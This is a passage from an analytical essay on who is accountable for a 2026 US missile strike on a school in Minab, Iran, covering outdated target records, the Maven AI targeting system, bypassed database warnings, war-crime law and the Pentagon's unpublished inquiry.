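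At least one analyst seems to have noticed something and reportedly made a note about the site in 2019, but in a software tool that had no connection to the target database. If the note identified the school, the American military had the correct information for more than six years but kept it where the people choosing targets wouldn't see it. A misfiled paper note could have done the same damage, but software may make the gap harder to suspect. Because Maven combines the work of several older systems on one screen, a user might reasonably assume that the screen shows everything the military knows about a building.

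The no-strike list should have been a separate safeguard. Schools belong on it, and an entry there might have stopped the attack even if the target record was wrong. An article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, argues that failing to keep such lists up to date could itself violate the law of war. Staff had probably failed both to remove the school from the target list and to add it to the no-strike list. The school may instead have been on both lists, and nobody compared them. Who is accountable may depend on which of these happened, because different people may have been responsible for keeping the lists and for comparing them.

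The target database produced warnings, but CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". According to CNN's account as relayed by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV in *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), the warnings were that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. That account doesn't make clear whether a commander saw a warning about the school's own record or waived many warnings at once.

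Haste is a poor excuse for the strike, because the target was a fixed building and the attack came on the first day of a war whose date the attackers had chosen. Spending ten minutes checking a recent satellite photograph of each of thirteen targets would have taken a little over two hours. Planners had many other sites to prepare and may have feared that a delay would cost them surprise, but they could have left a doubtful building off the list without delaying the rest of the attack.

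There were also fewer people to catch the mistake. Bloomberg's sources listed staffing cuts among the causes, and Lawfare's article had already urged investigators to examine whether Hegseth's dismantling of the military's civilian-protection bodies had helped make the attack possible. Proving the connection would be difficult, because an investigator would need to show that the staff who were cut used to check records of this kind and would have reached this one before the war began.

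Finally, somebody approved the strike. That person's name isn't public, and the outdated record may have affected how senior the person was. Staff who thought the building was military would have greatly underestimated the civilian harm, which could have kept the site's most dangerous target for civilians below the threshold for review by the Secretary of Defense or the President.

The crew that launched the missiles probably had no better information. Recent versions of the Tomahawk can change course in flight, but someone would first have had to learn that there was a school at the coordinates.

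### The dispute over Maven

In March, Semafor's sources blamed humans rather than AI for the strike. This was consistent with what else was known at the time. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report of 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and attributed the strike to outdated targeting data. Stanley's testimony in May about Maven's role in the war made it seem more likely that the system had been involved in the strike, but his figure of 13,000 targets covered the whole campaign.

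In September, Bloomberg gave AI a larger part in the strike, reporting that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report and adds that staff had used the system for work that once took analysts hours. Its headline goes further than Bloomberg's sources, who named AI as one cause among several.

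On 23 October the retired general David Petraeus told a conference in India that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. He was giving an opinion about an inquiry the Pentagon hadn't published. His opinion is compatible with everything Bloomberg reported, because a person can make the final decision and still rely too much on the program.

Semafor's sources and Bloomberg's may not disagree much either. If Maven copied a false entry from the target database into a list of recommendations, the software did what its makers intended, and people were to blame for the entry and for not checking it. One official could honestly have called that human error in March, and another could have called it overreliance on AI in September. Officials may also have had motives for their wording, since someone responsible for buying Maven would probably prefer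 to call it human error, while a commander who skipped a check might prefer to call it overreliance on AI.

"Recommended" could mean several things, and each would lead an investigator to different people.

| What Maven may have done | Who would have most to explain |
|---|---|
| Passed on an old entry from the target database | The people who kept the database and those who skipped the check |
| Classified the building from old photographs | Whoever supplied the photographs without setting an age limit |
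| Classified the building wrongly from recent photographs | The designers and testers, and whoever accepted the error rate |

Bloomberg's references to flawed intelligence and outdated images make the last possibility the least likely. If so, the Minab strike isn't a good example of the responsibility gap Matthias described, in which a machine learns to do something its makers couldn't have foreseen. Anyone could have foreseen that a program would make mistakes if staff gave it ten-year-old data.

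Whether Maven made any difference is also unconfirmed. Planners using the same database without it might have picked the same building, much as out-of-date maps contributed to the Belgrade embassy bombing. The Pentagon could test this by giving the original database to several teams of planners who had never heard of Minab, letting half of them use Maven, and counting how many teams in each group put the school on their target list. If the teams without Maven usually noticed that the record was old and the teams with it usually didn't, Bloomberg's sources would be right about overreliance.

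### The five questions for each person

The table applies the questions to the people in these accounts. Many of the answers are provisional because they depend on what unnamed officials told CNN and Bloomberg.

| Person | Contributed? | Could have known and acted? | Does a rule bind them? | Can anyone show it? | Has a body acted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who made the 2019 note | Only by not telling others | Knew something, but may have been unable to correct the database | Perhaps a duty to report | Yes, if the note survives | No known action |
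| Staff who kept the target database | Yes | Yes, from public sources | Probably | Partly, from the dates of changes | Inquiry, no known penalty |
| Staff who used Maven to prepare targets | Yes, if Bloomberg is right | Depends on their time and what they could see | Yes | Only if logs show what they opened | Inquiry, no known penalty |
| Commanders who bypassed the warnings | Yes, if CNN is right | Yes | Yes | Probably | Inquiry, no known penalty |
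| Officer who approved the strike | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes, inside the Pentagon | Inquiry, no known penalty |
| Launch crew | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes, inside the Pentagon | No known action |
| Officials who cut civilian-harm staff | Possibly | Knew the general danger, not this one | Unclear | The cuts, but hardly their effect | No known penalty |
| People who built or set up Maven | Possibly | Unknown | Unclear | Unknown | No known action |

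The staff who used Maven are the best example of people from whom automation may have hidden a fault. A recommendation produced in February 2026 looks new even if the facts behind it are ten years old. If the screen didn't show the age of the record, the staff had no reason to doubt this building more than any other. In that case, Holland Michel would call their part blameless. But someone could have seen the error, because public information showed the school, so his argument doesn't excuse the people whose job was to keep the record or verify the target.

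The software's warnings, by contrast, made accountability easier. A commander who overrode an alert about old data can't claim, as an officer using an old map could, that he never thought about its age. He knew that something might be wrong and had the power to act on it, which is usually the hardest condition to prove. If the database recorded who overrode the alert and when, an investigator wouldn't need a confession.

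The warnings also connect senior commanders to the strike, because CNN's sources say those commanders set the warnings aside. Elish's moral crumple zone would predict blame for a junior analyst who accepted Maven's recommendation, and the Pentagon may yet discipline one. But it would be hard to describe an analyst as the main culprit if superiors had already decided that the age of the data didn't matter.

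Blame for bypassing the warning depends heavily on how common such warnings were. If nine in ten records for Iran carried the same one, commanders may have come to treat it as a formality. It would then be harder to show that they had considered the risk to civilians, and easier to blame whoever let so many records go out of date before planning a war. If only a few records carried a warning, the commanders who bypassed it look much more culpable.

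### Whether it was a war crime

The UN mission is a panel of independent experts that the Human Rights Council created in 2022. In report A/HRC/63/61, dated 14 September 2026, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack" that kills or injures civilians or damages civilian property. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quotes the main passages. The mission concluded that the United States had acted "wilfully", by which it meant recklessly, and that the failure to identify the school was "beyond mere negligence". Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the experts also considered the school clearly identifiable.

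The law treats an attack as indiscriminate if the attackers don't direct it at a specific military objective. The mission seems to have reasoned that a building nobody has properly verified is only assumed to be a military objective, so even a missile aimed at that particular building shows indifference to what is really there. The mission wasn't accusing the Americans of trying to kill children, which would have been the separate crime of attacking civilians. The ICRC lists indiscriminate attacks as a war crime under customary law, though the Rome Statute doesn't include the crime under that name.

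Lawyers had been discussing recklessness since March. Amnesty argued that, if the facts were as they appeared, the strike would be a recklessly launched indiscriminate attack, and investigators should treat it as a possible war crime. Lawfare's article focused on individuals, who might be guilty if they had been reckless enough. Rona thought the attack almost certainly broke the duty to take precautions. He also explained why the charge of disproportionate harm to civilians doesn't fit. It requires weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and attackers who mistake a school for a military building don't expect civilian harm.

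Bo went furthest, telling the Asser Institute that the failure to take precautions was so obvious, and its result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to argue that the people who chose the target hadn't at least consciously accepted the risk. JusticeInfo doesn't regard errors like this as war crimes.

Rona (2026) judged in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. In *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, published in November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) discussed American accountability under the law of war.

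The case would be more convincing if it identified a person who was reckless. The mission attributed recklessness to the United States, but a criminal court has to find that a particular individual was reckless. The analyst may have known about the school without knowing that anyone planned to attack it. The commanders may have known that many records were old without knowing which buildings had changed, and a planner may have known only that Maven recommended the site. Together they had all the facts they needed to spare the school, but perhaps none of them knew enough to count as reckless. That would be a severe form of the problem of many hands. The state could still be responsible, since it acts through all of these people.

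The commanders who bypassed the warnings are the likeliest exception. A prosecutor would still have to show what they understood the danger to be. Old intelligence can mean that a school has opened in a former barracks, but it can also mean that a missile launcher has moved and that the attack will destroy an empty shed. A commander who thought only of wasted missiles wasn't consciously risking children's lives. The wording of the warning could decide this. "Record not reviewed since 2015" says nothing about civilians, while "current use of building unconfirmed" comes close to saying that there might be some inside. (Both wordings are invented.)

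Knowing what the commanders did about other old records might also help. If they ordered new photographs where a mistake could have endangered American aircraft but not where it could have endangered Iranian civilians, they understood the risk of using old data and cared about it selectively. If they ignored every warning, a court might more easily believe that they had stopped thinking about the warnings.

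"Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission can't bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) points out. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so the court could normally act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council referred the case, and the United States could veto a referral. An American court-martial is the most realistic place for a trial, and a charge of neglecting a duty would be much easier to prove there than a war crime.

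### The unpublished inquiry

Anzalone recounts that President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike without offering evidence, and later suggested that Iran also had Tomahawks. But American officials knew within hours that their own military was responsible, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry who are cited in PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, did not say publicly until 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In September, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) still said the United States had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

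The inquiry began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting. KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the inquiry was in its final stages by 19 June. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). On 23 October, nearly eight months after the strike, the Pentagon still hadn't published them, and it doesn't appear to have announced any discipline since. After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Pentagon took less than four months to publish a summary and announce that nobody would be punished. The families in Minab have received no explanation and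 no decision they could dispute.

Shalev reports that the UN mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. The mission called for full compensation to the victims, guarantees that such attacks wouldn't happen again, and independent investigations to hold those responsible to account. UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) records that the Human Rights Council discussed the mission's report on 21 September. The council can't compel an American officer to testify, however. Even the story of the bypassed warnings reached the public through unnamed sources. The warnings may well have left good evidence inside the Pentagon, but only the people who decide whether to discipline their colleagues can use it.

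Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. Although some officials blamed the strike partly on AI, software can quickly do the tedious work of comparing thousands of old records with recent photographs. If a program had flagged that a building listed as part of a military base contained a school, it might have saved 157 lives.

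How much the new checks help will depend on the evidence they use. The program can find errors in the target database by comparing it with recent satellite images, school registers or public maps. If it mainly compares the database with another military database copied from it, it will miss the copied errors. An officer who relied on the result would then have a stronger excuse than the staff at Minab had, because the officer could cite two programs that gave the same answer.

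The checks will also produce more warnings for people to resolve. Suppose Central Command keeps 5,000 target records, the program flags one in five as doubtful, and each flag takes a person half an hour to resolve. The flags would then take 500 hours to clear, which is a little over six working days for ten reviewers or more than twelve weeks for one. Most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams are reportedly gone, so unless someone else takes on the work, commanders may soon have another long list of warnings and more reason to bypass them.
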